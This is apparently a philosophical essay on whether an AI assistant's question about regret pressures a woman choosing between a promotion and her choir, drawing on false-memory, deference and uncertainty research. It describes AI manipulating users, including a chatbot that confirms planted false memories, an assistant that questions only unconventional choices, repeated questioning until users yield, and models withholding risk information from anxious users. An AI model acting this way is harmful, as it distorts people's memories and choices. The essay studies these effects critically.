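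People who had talked to Leon felt 0.43 standard deviations more accountable for their goals than people who had answered the written questions. Accountability here means feeling that you may have to justify your choices to someone who is judging them, which resembles the woman's urge to defend herself. Leon also seemed to take an interest in people's future progress, which may explain some of the effect. The assistant that asks the woman about regret doesn't promise to check on her later.

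Although Leon's users felt more accountable, their progress two weeks later did not differ significantly from the questionnaire group's. They also scored no lower on a measure of whether people pursue goals for reasons they personally endorse. This counts against the argument, because it suggests that people can feel answerable to an AI without adopting aims that aren't their own. But Leon was helping people form goals, a task that didn't call for questioning decisions they had already made.

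### Misleading questions from a police chatbot

The strongest evidence that an AI's questions can change what people think comes from a memory experiment in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). Elizabeth Loftus, whose earlier work showed that a question could make people remember a school bus that was never there, worked on the study. The researchers showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and then divided them into four groups of 50.

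One group answered no questions at this stage. The others answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the misleading questions was about a security camera in front of the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. Some people answered on a survey form, and others answered the same questions in a chat with what they were told was an AI police chatbot. The chatbot either kept to a script or also used a language model to comment on their answers.

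Everyone then completed a questionnaire about what they had seen, and did so again a week later. The table shows the average number of false memories out of five.

| Who asked the misleading questions | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Survey form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Chatbot with a script | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot that also commented on answers | 1.82 | 1.84 |

Participants questioned by the chatbot that commented on their answers had over three times as many false memories on the same day as those who were not questioned. The chatbot had instructions to confirm people's mistakes. When someone agreed that there was a camera by the car, it told them they were right and explained why the detail mattered. When another participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records. The participant later reported having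 seen the tattoo.

For the choir case, the most useful comparison is between the form and the scripted chatbot, because both asked the same questions and neither commented on the answers. The chatbot produced slightly more false memories, but the difference was not significant. Most of the effect of the chatbot's questions therefore seems to have come from their wording. People who found the AI more trustworthy also did not form significantly more false memories, which counts against an argument that relies on perceived authority. With 50 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of either kind.

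The group that saw no misleading questions also had more false memories after a week. Ordinary forgetting may explain this, but these people had already answered direct questions about the false details in the first questionnaire, such as whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo. Perhaps a question can plant an idea without presupposing it, as innuendo sometimes does.

#### Why memory is an imperfect stand-in for values

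A false memory is always a mistake, because the video shows whether there was a car. But if the assistant's question changes the woman's priorities, there is no record to check them against.

The witnesses also had less information to rely on than the woman does. They had watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute video of a stranger committing a crime, which they could not pause or replay, and they could reasonably suppose that a police chatbot had information they lacked. The woman has spent years of evenings with her choir, and she can think back over that experience after the assistant asks its question.

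In another respect, values may be easier to change than memories. A person can change what she is committed to, but a witness can't change whether a car was in front of the shop. If Chang is right that committing to an option creates a reason for it, a question that weakened the woman's commitment would also remove part of what made the choir the right choice for her.

People also rely on memory when they decide what they value. To judge whether she will regret refusing the promotion, the woman has to recall what her evenings are like. If the assistant asked, "What will you do on the nights when rehearsal feels like a chore?", she might start to remember more rehearsals as chores than there were. She could then revise her priorities sensibly, but on the basis of a false memory. The question she actually received contains no such assumption, so this danger is smaller for her.

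### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied only who seemed to be asking a mild question about a personal decision. The closest is *Can AI interview?* (2026), in which Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues interviewed 41 university students by text chat about times they had needed academic help, and told each student whether the interviewer was an AI or a human.

Students could press a button to skip a question, and only those with the AI interviewer did so, 22 times in total. This may mean that people feel freer to ignore a machine, but the AI also asked more than twice as many questions, which gave students more to skip. Both kinds of interviewer made up their own follow-up questions, so the questions differed as well as the interviewers. The researchers studied how useful the answers were and did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

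A better test would recruit people who are considering a job offer or promotion and leaning towards a choice that depends on their own values. Each person would write a short account of the decision and their reasons, then rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they favoured each option. They would then read "Are you sure you won't regret that?" and reply. Everyone who received the question would see the same words after the same delay, and nothing else from the asker. The researchers would randomly assign participants to five groups.

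| Who asks | Purpose of the group |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Shows how far people change their minds just by thinking again |
| A card from a shuffled pack | Shows what the words do when nobody has chosen them |
| A friend | Shows the effect of someone who knows the participant well but may have a stake |
| A career expert | Shows the effect of a human who seems informed and impartial |
| An AI assistant | Tests the claim |

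The card serves the same purpose as the fishbowl in the experiment on leading questions. It should be as good as the AI at reminding someone of a real reason to reconsider, so any additional change in the AI group would have to come from what people believe about the asker. As in some studies of moral advice, the words would stay the same while the apparent source changed.

The friend, the expert and the AI could all be real. Each would read the participant's account and then send this one question, as arranged in advance, whatever the account said. The pack of cards would need a small deception, because every card would have to carry the same question.

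*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) reports that participants tended to associate the label "AI interviewer" with job interviews, which could make any question feel like a test. "AI assistant" would be a safer label and closer to the choir case.

After replying, participants would mark the scale again so the researchers could measure how far they had moved from their original choice. They would also report how pushed they felt, what they thought the asker believed, how informed and impartial the asker seemed, and whether they had thought of any new reasons. The researchers would use these answers to test each step of the argument. The scale should come first, because asking people whether they felt pushed might make them stick to their original choice. A week later, the researchers would follow up to find out what participants had done about the job.

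Asking participants whether they felt pushed is not enough, because people may not notice pressure. At the end of the session, the researchers could also tell participants that the asker would have sent the same question whatever they had written, then have them mark the scale again. Someone who had changed her mind only because the AI seemed to doubt her should move back towards her first choice, while someone who had changed it because she remembered that her choir was about to fold should stay where she was. The test would miss some cases of pressure, because some people would stick with their new choice just to seem consistent.

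Several results would support only part of the argument. If the AI and the expert both moved people more than the card did, and by similar amounts, the question would work as pressure, but the effect would not be specific to AI. If people felt more pushed by the AI than by the card but kept to their choices, premise 4 would look doubtful for questions, though it might still hold for advice. And if the AI changed more minds than the card but those people stood by their new choices for good reasons they had thought of themselves, Rossi would have the better explanation.

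Finding that the AI moves people no further from their choices than the card does, and makes them feel no more pushed, would refute the claim, at least for this question and for people like these. A statistically insignificant difference would not be enough, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. The researchers would have to decide in advance on the smallest difference worth caring about and then show that the true difference is smaller. If they chose 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally called a small effect, they would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling it out on either measure when there is really no difference.

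## When giving way is reasonable and when a question is pressure

Premise 5 is that on value questions, what the assistant knows does not justify a person in giving way to the assistant. The finding that many people follow AI advice doesn't show whether this premise is true, because they could be right or wrong to follow it.

The premise covers several kinds of knowledge. The assistant might know more than the woman about the facts, such as how often her firm repeats an offer. It might have a better record than she does of what she has valued in the past. It might even know better than she does what is worth valuing. She could reasonably defer to it about the firm without deferring to it about how much singing is worth.

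### Deferring about the facts

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends deference in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She uses "epistemic authority" to mean a source that a conscientious person relies on in place of their own efforts to find the truth about a subject. Baril's review of *Epistemic Authority* explains that the argument starts from self-trust. People can't check whether their memory and senses are reliable without using them, so it is rational to trust them. Other people have similar faculties, so consistency requires some trust in them too. Some of them are better placed than a given person to find the truth about certain subjects, and that person should treat them as authorities.

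On Zagzebski's account, when a person treats someone as an authority, the authority's belief replaces the person's own reasons on the question, a feature called preemption. If the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had reason to believe that instead. The person is justified in deferring this way if they carefully judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the matter out themselves. Zagzebski thinks even thermometers and GPS systems can be authorities in this sense, so an AI assistant presumably could be too.

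Setting one's own reasons aside and following an authority can lead to fewer errors than combining those reasons with the authority's view. Keren explains in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* that Zagzebski supports this with Joseph Raz's argument about selling shares. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a financial adviser is right 90% of the time, an investor is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the investor always follows the adviser, she is wrong 10% of the time. They disagree in 34% of cases, and the adviser is right in about four-fifths of those, so she does worse if she sometimes overrules him.

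Keren objects that this works for selling shares but not for beliefs, because a person can also suspend judgement. If the investor only wanted to avoid false beliefs, she could believe the adviser when he agreed with her and otherwise form no opinion. She would then be wrong in only 3% of cases but have no opinion in 34%. She can't do this with the shares, because not deciding has the same result as not selling.

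The woman with the choir can suspend judgement about whether she will regret refusing the promotion, but if she never answers her firm, it will give the job to someone else. She may therefore have to decide without knowing whether she would regret refusing, and she need not adopt the assistant's forecast just because she has none of her own.

Keren also argues that an epistemic authority can only pass on good reasons it already has. A government can create a reason to drive on the left by ordering everyone to do so, but an expert who asserts something without grounds gives her listeners only a misleading reason to believe it. Being slightly more reliable than the listener isn't enough either. In Keren's example, Al, a confused student, isn't justified in believing Sue, a second-year student, merely because his own guess would be even worse.

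When the assistant asks the woman about regret without explaining why, the question gives her, at most, a reason to think again or to ask why it asked. However much the assistant knows about careers, it has no knowledge to pass on if it had no particular grounds for asking. Even if it had grounds, she doesn't know what they are.

Lange lists four circumstances in which a user should withhold or reconsider deference to an AI that is generally reliable:

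- The question falls outside the area in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

None of these necessarily applies when the assistant tells the woman what the tax on her new salary would be. But at least two apply when it predicts that she will regret her decision. Being right about tax doesn't show that an assistant can predict how one particular singer will feel in five years, and she knows things about her evenings that she has never told it. Lange warns that users may overlook this because they tend to assume a successful AI has already taken their reasons into account.

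*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further and denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise. This makes little difference to the woman, because she can sensibly rely on a source that isn't an expert, as she would rely on a thermometer for the temperature.

### Deferring about what she has valued

Now suppose the woman has talked to the assistant for two years. It may remember things about her priorities that she has forgotten. Benjamin Lang, an Oxford philosopher (not the Benjamin Lange who wrote about deference to AI), thinks an assistant could make good use of such knowledge.

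In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) imagines a personalised adviser that builds one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be. Its advice aims to narrow the gap between them. It tells her what it thinks she would tell herself if she were more like that person, and never what is good in general.

The difficulty arises when the person being advised denies holding a value that is in the model of her values. The adviser could hold her to her old values, which Lang calls dropping anchor, or accept whatever she says now, which he calls chasing the horizon. He gives three possible explanations for her denial: the model may have been wrong about her, her values may have changed, or she may still hold the value but deny it, perhaps because living up to it is hard. For example, a lapsed vegetarian who wants some meat might decide that she never really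 cared about animals.

Lang wants the adviser and the user to work out which explanation is right by giving each other reasons. If the user's change of mind is abrupt, important and poorly explained, the adviser may expect more from her before accepting that her values have changed. She only has to show that the new values are now hers, not that they are better.

#### The 132 occasions

Matthieu Queloz replied in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) that liberal societies should worry first about domination, and that conversations between people and such advisers would be very unequal. In a passage that Lang quotes, Queloz imagines an adviser telling a user, "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions", and calling her present view an outlier. He argues that the adviser's superhuman memory and analysis would give it an authority that she might find hard to resist, whether or not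 the adviser was right.

Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, accepts this description but doesn't see a problem. He argues that overwhelming evidence should be hard to resist, even when it might be mistaken. He compares the adviser to 30 close friends and relatives who all remember the user feeling differently, and to a detailed journal in which she discovers the same pattern. He reasons that if she should take the friends, relatives and journal seriously, she should also take the adviser seriously.

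Lang is right when the claim is about the past. If the woman says she has never cared about money, but she told the assistant on 132 evenings that she did, she should probably correct herself. It would be odd to reject the evidence only because a machine recorded it.

But his comparisons may make the evidence look stronger than it is. Thirty friends have seen her in different places and can correct one another, and she can read every page of her journal. The assistant is a single source reporting on its own records. To judge its claim, she would need to know how it counted the occasions and how many were evidence against the claim.

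She would also need to know when she tends to use the assistant. If she opens it after bad days at work but never after a good rehearsal, her messages will contain far more about her career than about singing. All 132 occasions could be genuine and still misrepresent what she cares about. Queloz's concern about authority is strongest here, because an exact number sounds like the result of a careful survey.

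It also matters who controls the adviser. Lang says a properly personalised adviser would take in information only from its user, so outsiders could influence it only through basic assumptions built into it, for example about how values change. He concedes that it would be hard to verify that an adviser worked this way. If the woman's employer supplied the assistant, she would have good reason to wonder how it had chosen its evidence.

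#### When her values have changed

The record is much less useful if the woman's values have changed. Suppose she spent two years telling the assistant that she wanted to lead a department. Then her father died, and she realised that she would rather spend her evenings singing with friends. The first time she says so, the count is 132 to one against her. A real change of values and a passing mood both look like outliers at first, so the assistant can't tell them apart from the count alone.

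Other evidence could help explain the change, such as her father's death or a slow loss of interest in her work. It would also help to see whether she felt the same way a month later. Lang's adviser would ask about such things. Lang recognises that experiences can transform people's values, and that people sometimes can't say why they value things differently. When they can't, he thinks the adviser should wait before updating its model.

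That seems a reasonable rule for updating a model, but a poor one for deciding who is right about the promotion. People often begin to care about something before they can explain its value, as Lang himself notes in discussing the philosopher Agnes Callard. A newcomer to choral music may go to rehearsals partly to find out what other people hear in it. If she must justify a new value before anyone takes it seriously, her old values have an unfair advantage. The assistant may be unsure whether she has changed, but she doesn't need its agreement to act.

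Records of the past also leave out what she has yet to decide. Queloz has objected that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide." In related work, Queloz (2025) argues that values do not form a system tidy enough for a model to infer some of them from others, and that this limits both personalised and general-purpose AI moral advisers. Lang agrees that an AI can't make a person's decision for them, which is why he wants it to reason with them. This also fits Chang's view that people can create reasons by committing themselves, because the assistant can't find a reason in old messages if the woman has only just created it.

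Lang describes a further danger, which he calls the interference problem. If a user thinks the adviser knows her better than she does, she may believe a false description of her values and then change to fit it. The woman might accept that she is "really" ambitious, take the job, and spend so much time on it that the description comes true. Her later behaviour would then seem to confirm that the description was right from the start.

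She can therefore reasonably defer to a good record of what she used to say and do. That record is weaker evidence of what she values now, and it gives her no reason to let the assistant decide what she will value in future.

### Deferring about what is worth valuing

The remaining possibility is that the assistant knows better than the woman whether singing is worth more than a career. Philosophers have mostly discussed the related question of whether people should adopt moral views on someone else's word.

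Taking someone's word that eating meat is wrong seems odder than taking a stranger's directions as a tourist. Sarah McGrath argued in 2011 that this contrast is a puzzle for anyone who thinks experts can know moral facts much as they can know facts about geography. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference arouses the same kind of suspicion as deference to a peer, who is no better placed to judge.

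#### The case against

Alison Hills offers a different explanation in *Moral Testimony* (2013), which discusses the idea that people should try to gain moral understanding and use it to make their own judgements. Someone with this understanding grasps why an action is wrong, whereas someone who defers may know only that it is. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* connects this idea with Kant's view that a person should act from duty. Someone who does the right thing only because she was told to isn't acting for the reasons that make it right.

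In earlier work, Hills held that normal adults have strong reasons not to defer to moral experts, though she said there are probably exceptions. Her argument leaves room for conversation, and *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that people can gain moral understanding from what others tell them when the exchange is cooperative rather than deferential. If the assistant explained what it saw in the promotion, the woman could consider the explanation without taking its conclusion on trust.

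#### The case for

Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, gives the best-known argument for deferring to others' moral judgment. As Knutzen summarises it in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, people have a duty to reduce their risk of doing wrong, so refusing to defer can be reckless if they reasonably believe that someone else is more likely to judge correctly. For example, a doctor choosing between two patients would have a poor excuse for ignoring a wiser colleague if her only reason was that she wanted to work out the ethics for herself.

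*A plea for moral deference* rejects the common objection that there is nobody to defer to because nobody is a moral expert, calling it both mistaken and confused. People seem to differ in moral judgement, and most can think of someone whose judgement they trust more than their own.

Knutzen looks for a position between these two. He thinks there is a general presumption against moral deference, but that other reasons can outweigh it. He also distinguishes forming a belief on someone's word from continuing to hold it on that basis. A student might accept a professor's moral conclusion in class, before he can follow the argument, and come to understand it later. It would be more worrying if he still believed the conclusion 20 years later only because the professor had said so, though believing a fact about arctic foxes for the same reason would not raise that worry.

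#### What this means for the choir

These arguments don't apply neatly to the woman's choice, because she isn't asking whether refusing a promotion would be morally wrong. Enoch's argument depends on the risk of wronging people. It might give her a reason to listen to someone wiser if she had a child who needed the extra money. But if the choice mainly affects her own evenings, she can trust her own judgement without being reckless with anyone else's life.

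Hills's argument also loses some force, since the woman isn't trying to act from duty. But Baril makes a related suggestion in her criticism of Zagzebski, that coming to one's own understanding of important matters may be part of living well. Baril has moral and religious beliefs in mind, but the same could be true of deciding how to spend one's evenings. A woman who gave up singing because a program's responses made it seem unimportant would have a career she couldn't explain to herself, even if it was a good one.

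Another problem with treating the assistant as an authority here is that, although the woman can check its claims about tax against the tax rules, she has no comparable way to learn how often it is right about the worth of singing. If Chang is right, there may be no better option for it to know about. Even if Chang is wrong, the woman needs grounds for thinking the assistant has good reasons for its view. If it states those reasons, she can weigh them herself and no longer needs to defer.

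Deferring to someone about what is worthwhile can still be sensible as an experiment. People often try an unfamiliar kind of music because a friend with good taste says it is worth the effort. They do it to find out for themselves, and they can stop if they don't like it. The woman could also try out the idea that her career matters more, but resigning from the choir and accepting the post would commit her before she knew whether she agreed. Knutzen says that even initial deference is called for only when the matter is urgent, and the woman's firm might well let her answer next week.

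In *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018), Valerie Tiberius argues that a person's life goes well to the extent that she fulfils values that suit her, so someone who wants to help her should start from those values. The helper needs humility, because he may misunderstand what she cares about or mistake his own priorities for hers. A friend who had always wanted to run a department might sincerely believe he was reminding the woman of her own ambitions. An assistant could make a similar mistake if it had learned what people usually want from promotions and assumed she wanted the same.

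Premise 5 is therefore too broad. The assistant's knowledge can justify the woman in giving way about facts, and sometimes about what she used to value, but rarely about what is worth wanting. The argument about pressure can rest on this narrower premise, because "Are you sure you won't regret that?" contains no facts and refers to nothing in her past.

### Pressure, persuasion, coercion and manipulation

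A question can lead someone to change her mind without good reason, without being coercive or manipulative. The table shows how these kinds of influence differ.

| Kind of influence | How it works | What it might look like for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers a reason or fact that she can weigh | "Your firm hasn't repeated an offer in ten years." |
| Coercion | Uses a threat to make an option too costly | Her manager says she will lose her present job if she refuses. |
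| Manipulation | Gets round her judgement or exploits a weakness in it, usually on purpose | A company that sells career coaching has its assistant bring up regret because worried people buy more. |
| Pressure | Pushes on her choice beyond any reason or information it supplies | She changes her mind only because the assistant seems to doubt her. |

Pressure works differently from even mild coercion. The manager's threat changes what will happen if she refuses, so it gives her a real reason to accept, though one he had no right to create. The assistant's question leaves her options unchanged. In this respect it is closer to a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that affects what people do without taking any option away. Default enrolment in a pension is a common example.

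Manipulators often use pressure, as the coaching company does. A single sentence can also combine persuasion and pressure. If the assistant says that the firm never repeats its offers and adds "Are you sure?", the fact may be a good reason for her to change her mind, while the question pushes her a little further than the fact warrants.

The card in the proposed experiment can separate the two here as well. The fact about her firm would matter just as much printed on a card, if she could confirm it, but the added "Are you sure?" would matter less.

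#### Why asking isn't enough

A defender of questions might argue that they can't threaten anyone's independence, because the person who answers does the thinking. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, agrees that questions can change people's minds while leaving them in charge. Suppose you think that knowledge is justified true belief. A philosopher asks whether you know it is noon if your watch shows noon and it is noon, but the watch has stopped. Most people conclude that you don't know, and many then revise their view of knowledge. The revised view is their own, even though someone else asked the question.

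A question can pressure someone even when it contains nothing false and leaves all his options open. Koralus gives the example of someone hurriedly ordering dinner through an app. Left alone, he would choose fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and he would make the same choice if he thought about it carefully. But the app asks, "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?" He worries about missing out and orders the most popular option instead, a choice he wouldn't endorse on reflection.

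Koralus explains the difference with an idea he calls erotetic equilibrium ("erotetic" means having to do with questions). A person's judgement is in equilibrium if she would keep it no matter which relevant questions she considered. A question preserves her autonomy, meaning her ownership of her judgements, if it helps her towards such judgements. The question about the stopped watch does this, unlike the one about the popular dinner.

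If the assistant's question led the woman to favour the promotion, she could test that change of mind by asking herself whether she might also regret accepting it, and whether the same question from a stranger would have worried her. If she still wanted the job after considering both, there would be good reason to think the choice was her own. If she stopped wanting it as soon as she thought about losing her evenings, the assistant's question had probably worked more like the app's.

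She doesn't have to consider every possible question. Koralus says that someone enjoying dinner with friends need not ask whether she would have had even better company at another table. In the same way, the woman can be content with her choir without examining every other life she might have had. An assistant that kept raising alternatives could make her doubt a sound decision just because she had never compared it with all of them.

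Koralus adds that the questioner must be trying to help the person reach equilibrium. This seems too strict, because he accepts that noticing something unexpected can raise an issue as well as a philosopher can, and an unexpected thing, such as a stopped watch, has no intention to help. Good intentions aren't enough either, because a kind question can still make someone act on a worry that she would reject on reflection. Her autonomy depends mostly on how the question affects her thinking. The questioner's aim matters more in deciding whom to blame.

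#### Can pressure be wrong if nobody intends it?

Suppose a manager says "Off already?" whenever someone leaves at five. He means it to be friendly, but his staff begin to stay until six. He hasn't manipulated them, and at first he may not be at fault. Once he learns that they are staying late because of the remark, he has a reason to stop. If he carries on because he never meant any harm, his staff can fairly complain that he is being careless with their time.

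The same reasoning could apply to an assistant, whether or not it can intend anything. The people who build and run it can find out how its questions affect users. If they learn that a routine question does little good and makes people abandon decisions they had good reasons for, they are responsible if they leave it in. Negligence describes this better than manipulation does, and it doesn't require anyone to have wanted the woman to leave her choir.

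One objection is that any reply could influence her, even a cheerful offer to draft the refusal, so it may seem unfair to criticise one kind of influence. Lang similarly argues that advice from a personalised adviser would be useless if it had no influence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Koralus discusses, says that nudges are inevitable and counts even a sunny day or a romantic moon as part of the setting that shapes people's choices.

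Koralus replies that it is hard to find rewordings of a choice that reliably change what people choose, so many wordings probably make little difference. A designer's plan also differs from the moon's influence, because a company can be held responsible for its assistant, while nobody is responsible for the moon. So the fact that some influence is inevitable doesn't excuse influence that someone could easily have avoided.

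Pressure is sometimes justified. If the woman were about to send her manager an insulting resignation letter at two in the morning, a question that made her uncomfortable enough to wait until breakfast might be worth asking. It would delay something she couldn't undo and leave her free to send the letter later. The assistant has much less reason to unsettle her when she politely turns down a promotion after some thought.

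### Four versions of the question

Small changes to the choir example show how much depends on what surrounds the question.

#### It reveals a fact she lacked

The assistant asks, "Are you sure you won't regret that? Your choir's website says it is closing in June." The woman didn't know this, and she decides to take the job. Her change of mind is reasonable if the choir is closing, which she can check by ringing the conductor. She would have reacted the same way to a notice on the rehearsal-room door.

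This is mainly persuasion, though it could mislead her if the assistant left out something equally relevant. Perhaps the singers are forming a new choir in July, according to the same website. Each statement would be true, but she would have deferred to a selection of facts that favoured one side. The mention of regret also adds an unnecessary judgement to the news about the choir.

#### She asked for it

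The woman tells the assistant, "Challenge me on this before I reply to my manager." The assistant then asks whether she is sure she won't regret refusing. The words are the same, but she has much less reason to read a hidden opinion into them because she knows why it asked. The fishbowl in the experiment on leading questions similarly gave observers an innocent explanation for one-sided questions.

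She has also chosen to be uncomfortable for a while, as people do when they ask a friend to find holes in a plan. Her choice makes the question easier to justify, but not everything that might follow. She asked for help testing her decision, so if she also had doubts about the job, questioning only her refusal would be a poor response. Lang points out that users of a personalised adviser may find it hard to predict how it will influence them, which limits how much they can agree to in advance.

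#### It comes again after she has answered

The woman replies, "Yes, I'm sure. I've thought about it for weeks." The assistant asks, "But are you really sure you won't regret it?" Its first question could have been a simple request for information, but she has now answered it. Unless something has changed, asking again mainly suggests that her answer wasn't good enough.

This is the clearest case of pressure among the four. She has no new fact to consider, and giving in may be the easiest way to stop the questions. If she had said she was unsure, or had mentioned a new plan that depended on the higher salary, repeating the question could have been a response to what she said.

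Although the case is clear, repetition may not be effective. In the careers trial, repeated requests to decide did not significantly predict more doubt, and the woman might just get annoyed and close the window. Still, this version suggests a risk in Lang's proposal that an adviser resist revising its model of a user until she has supported her claim to have changed. If the adviser resisted by repeatedly asking her the same question, she might agree with it because she was tired.

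#### It comes only when a choice is unconventional

In the last version, the assistant asks people who turn down promotions whether they will regret it, but never asks people who accept them. Each person who is asked sees only one mild question, so the woman can't detect the pattern from her own conversation.

Suppose the question makes one person in 20 change her mind, whichever way she was leaning. If the assistant asked 1,000 people who planned to refuse a promotion and 1,000 who planned to accept, 50 would switch in each direction. If it asked only those who planned to refuse, 50 would switch to accepting and none would switch the other way, so the assistant would have favoured careers over other priorities even though it never recommended a job.

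The woman might also misread the question as a sign that the assistant had noticed something about her, when it had noticed only that most people don't refuse promotions. You can't tell much from how unusual a choice is about whether a particular person should make it, and people who make unusual choices may already have had to defend them to their families.

The pattern would be easier to defend if good evidence showed that people regret refusing promotions much more often than accepting them. Then the assistant would have a reason to treat the two groups differently, and it could tell her so. Without such evidence, it would be putting pressure on people for being unconventional.

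Koralus worries about this sort of influence because personalised messages leave people without a shared experience to discuss. Everyone can see and argue about a warning label on a bottle, but the woman doesn't know what the assistant asked the colleague who took the promotion. One of Queloz's conditions for personalised advisers is that the public should be able to contest the norms they follow. Before the public could contest this assistant's norms, someone would have to compare many conversations and notice which choices it never questioned.

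## How an assistant can signal uncertainty about value questions

When the assistant asks the woman with the choir, "Are you sure you won't regret that?", she has to guess how certain the assistant itself is, and she may wrongly assume it has a firm opinion. The assistant could prevent this by telling her what it is unsure about. Saying only "I'm not sure" would be too vague, because the assistant might be unsure about the facts, about what she values or about what is worth valuing.

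### Three kinds of uncertainty

| What the assistant is unsure about | What it could say | Does a percentage suit it? |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | "I'd guess there's a 30% chance that your firm will repeat the offer, but I know very little about your firm." | Yes |
| What she values | "You mention the choir often, but I can't tell whether it matters more to you than the money would." | Sometimes |
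| What is right or worth choosing | "I don't know whether evenings of singing are worth more than a bigger career, and I'm no better placed to judge that than you are." | Rarely |

A percentage suits a factual forecast because someone can check it. If an assistant gives 1,000 events a 30% chance and about 300 of them happen, its forecasts are well calibrated. The woman can't judge calibration from one job offer, but the assistant's developers can judge it from many. However, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) note in *I'm Not Sure, But…* that even experts often misinterpret numbers, while most people find words less precise but more intuitive.

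A forecast about what she values is harder to check. The assistant could say there is an 80% chance that she will still prefer the choir in a month, and she could wait to find out. But hearing the forecast might change what she prefers, especially if she thinks the assistant knows her well.

If the assistant said there was a "60% chance that the choir is worth more", nothing that happened later would show that the number was too high or too low. If Chang is right that two options can be on a par, the 60% may not describe any fact. People can still be surer of some values than of others, and some philosophers express this in numbers. But the woman would probably take 60% for the result of a calculation, even though the assistant has no record of being right about such things.

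If the assistant said "There's a 40% chance you'll regret refusing", she could also easily take this forecast to mean that there's a 40% chance refusing is wrong.

### Hedged wording

A hedge is a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" that weakens a speaker's commitment to what follows. It should lead listeners to give the statement less weight and rely more on their own judgement or on other sources.

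Kim and colleagues asked 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some could see answers from a fictional AI search engine. People who saw answers with first-person hedges had less confidence in them, agreed with them less often and got more questions right than people who saw answers without hedges. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

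The researchers hedged the search engine's answers at random, so it sometimes sounded unsure when it was right and sure when it was wrong. People still did better, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. A hedge can therefore make people more careful even if it doesn't indicate which answers to doubt.

Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer after different opening phrases:

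| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I would say it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

The same phrase can also have different effects in different settings. In *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played trivia games with several AI agents, with 50 new participants in each of three experiments. Players saw only the start of an agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's…", and chose whether to rely on the hidden answer or look it up later. When an agent used a moderately confident phrase, such as "I believe it's", players relied on it more often if it usually sounded unsure than if it usually sounded certain. They also relied on agents less for subjects such as law and philosophy than for mathematics, which is mildly reassuring about value questions.

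#### Can a hedge make a source more trustworthy?

The result about usually unsure agents suggests that admitting uncertainty can make people trust a source's other remarks more. Suppose the assistant has told the woman that it isn't sure about her pension, her notice period or the tax on her new salary. If it then says "I believe you'd regret this", she may assume that this is something it does know.

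Kim and colleagues write that a hedge could also backfire by making a system seem more human or more open about its limits, since both can increase trust. In marketing research they cite, first-person hedges such as "I feel like" were more persuasive than impersonal ones. But in their own experiment, first-person hedges reduced reliance, so a hedge doesn't usually seem to strengthen the statement it qualifies.

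More recent work suggests that a signal of doubt can also make users doubt themselves. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of displaying an AI's uncertainty. People agreed with the AI more when the display marked uncertainty on individual words or parts of words. They were less confident in their own final answers when it used a single mark for the whole answer or marked the relationships that the answer asserted. Marking relationships also led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches.

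Hedges are also an unreliable sign of uncertainty. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites 2025 research in which models hedged often, but their hedges didn't consistently match their certainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites another 2025 study, in which models explained probabilities less often when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. If current models still do this, a worried user would learn less about the risks than a calm one.

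These experiments used statements, mostly on matters with right answers. A hedge weakens a claim, but the assistant's question doesn't make one. "I'm not sure, but are you sure you won't regret that?" might sound more like an opinion, because the hedge implies that the assistant has a view to be unsure about. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that hedges in a long answer leave users to work out which doubts matter and what to do about them. "I don't know whether your firm repeats its offers" would leave the woman less to work out.

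### Saying why it asks, or that it asks everyone

People read an opinion into a question when they assume the asker had a particular reason for asking it. If the assistant has an innocent reason, it can say so, for example with "I ask everyone this before I draft a reply" or "I'm asking because it affects how I word your refusal." The best evidence for this approach is the fishbowl experiment, where an innocent explanation removed the questions' influence. The observers were judging a stranger, so an explanation might work less well on someone who is anxious about her own decision.

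A question asked for an innocent reason can still have a side effect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied clarifying questions, which an assistant asks to find out what a user wants. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half got a recommendation straight away, and the other half answered two clarifying questions first.

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. In the smart-lock task, for example, the user needed the lock installed within a week, and the assistant could ask whether she wanted to install it herself. Its recommendation might then respect her preference but miss the deadline. People accepted such mistakes more often when the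 assistant had asked about that part of the decision, as if asking meant the assistant had taken care of it.

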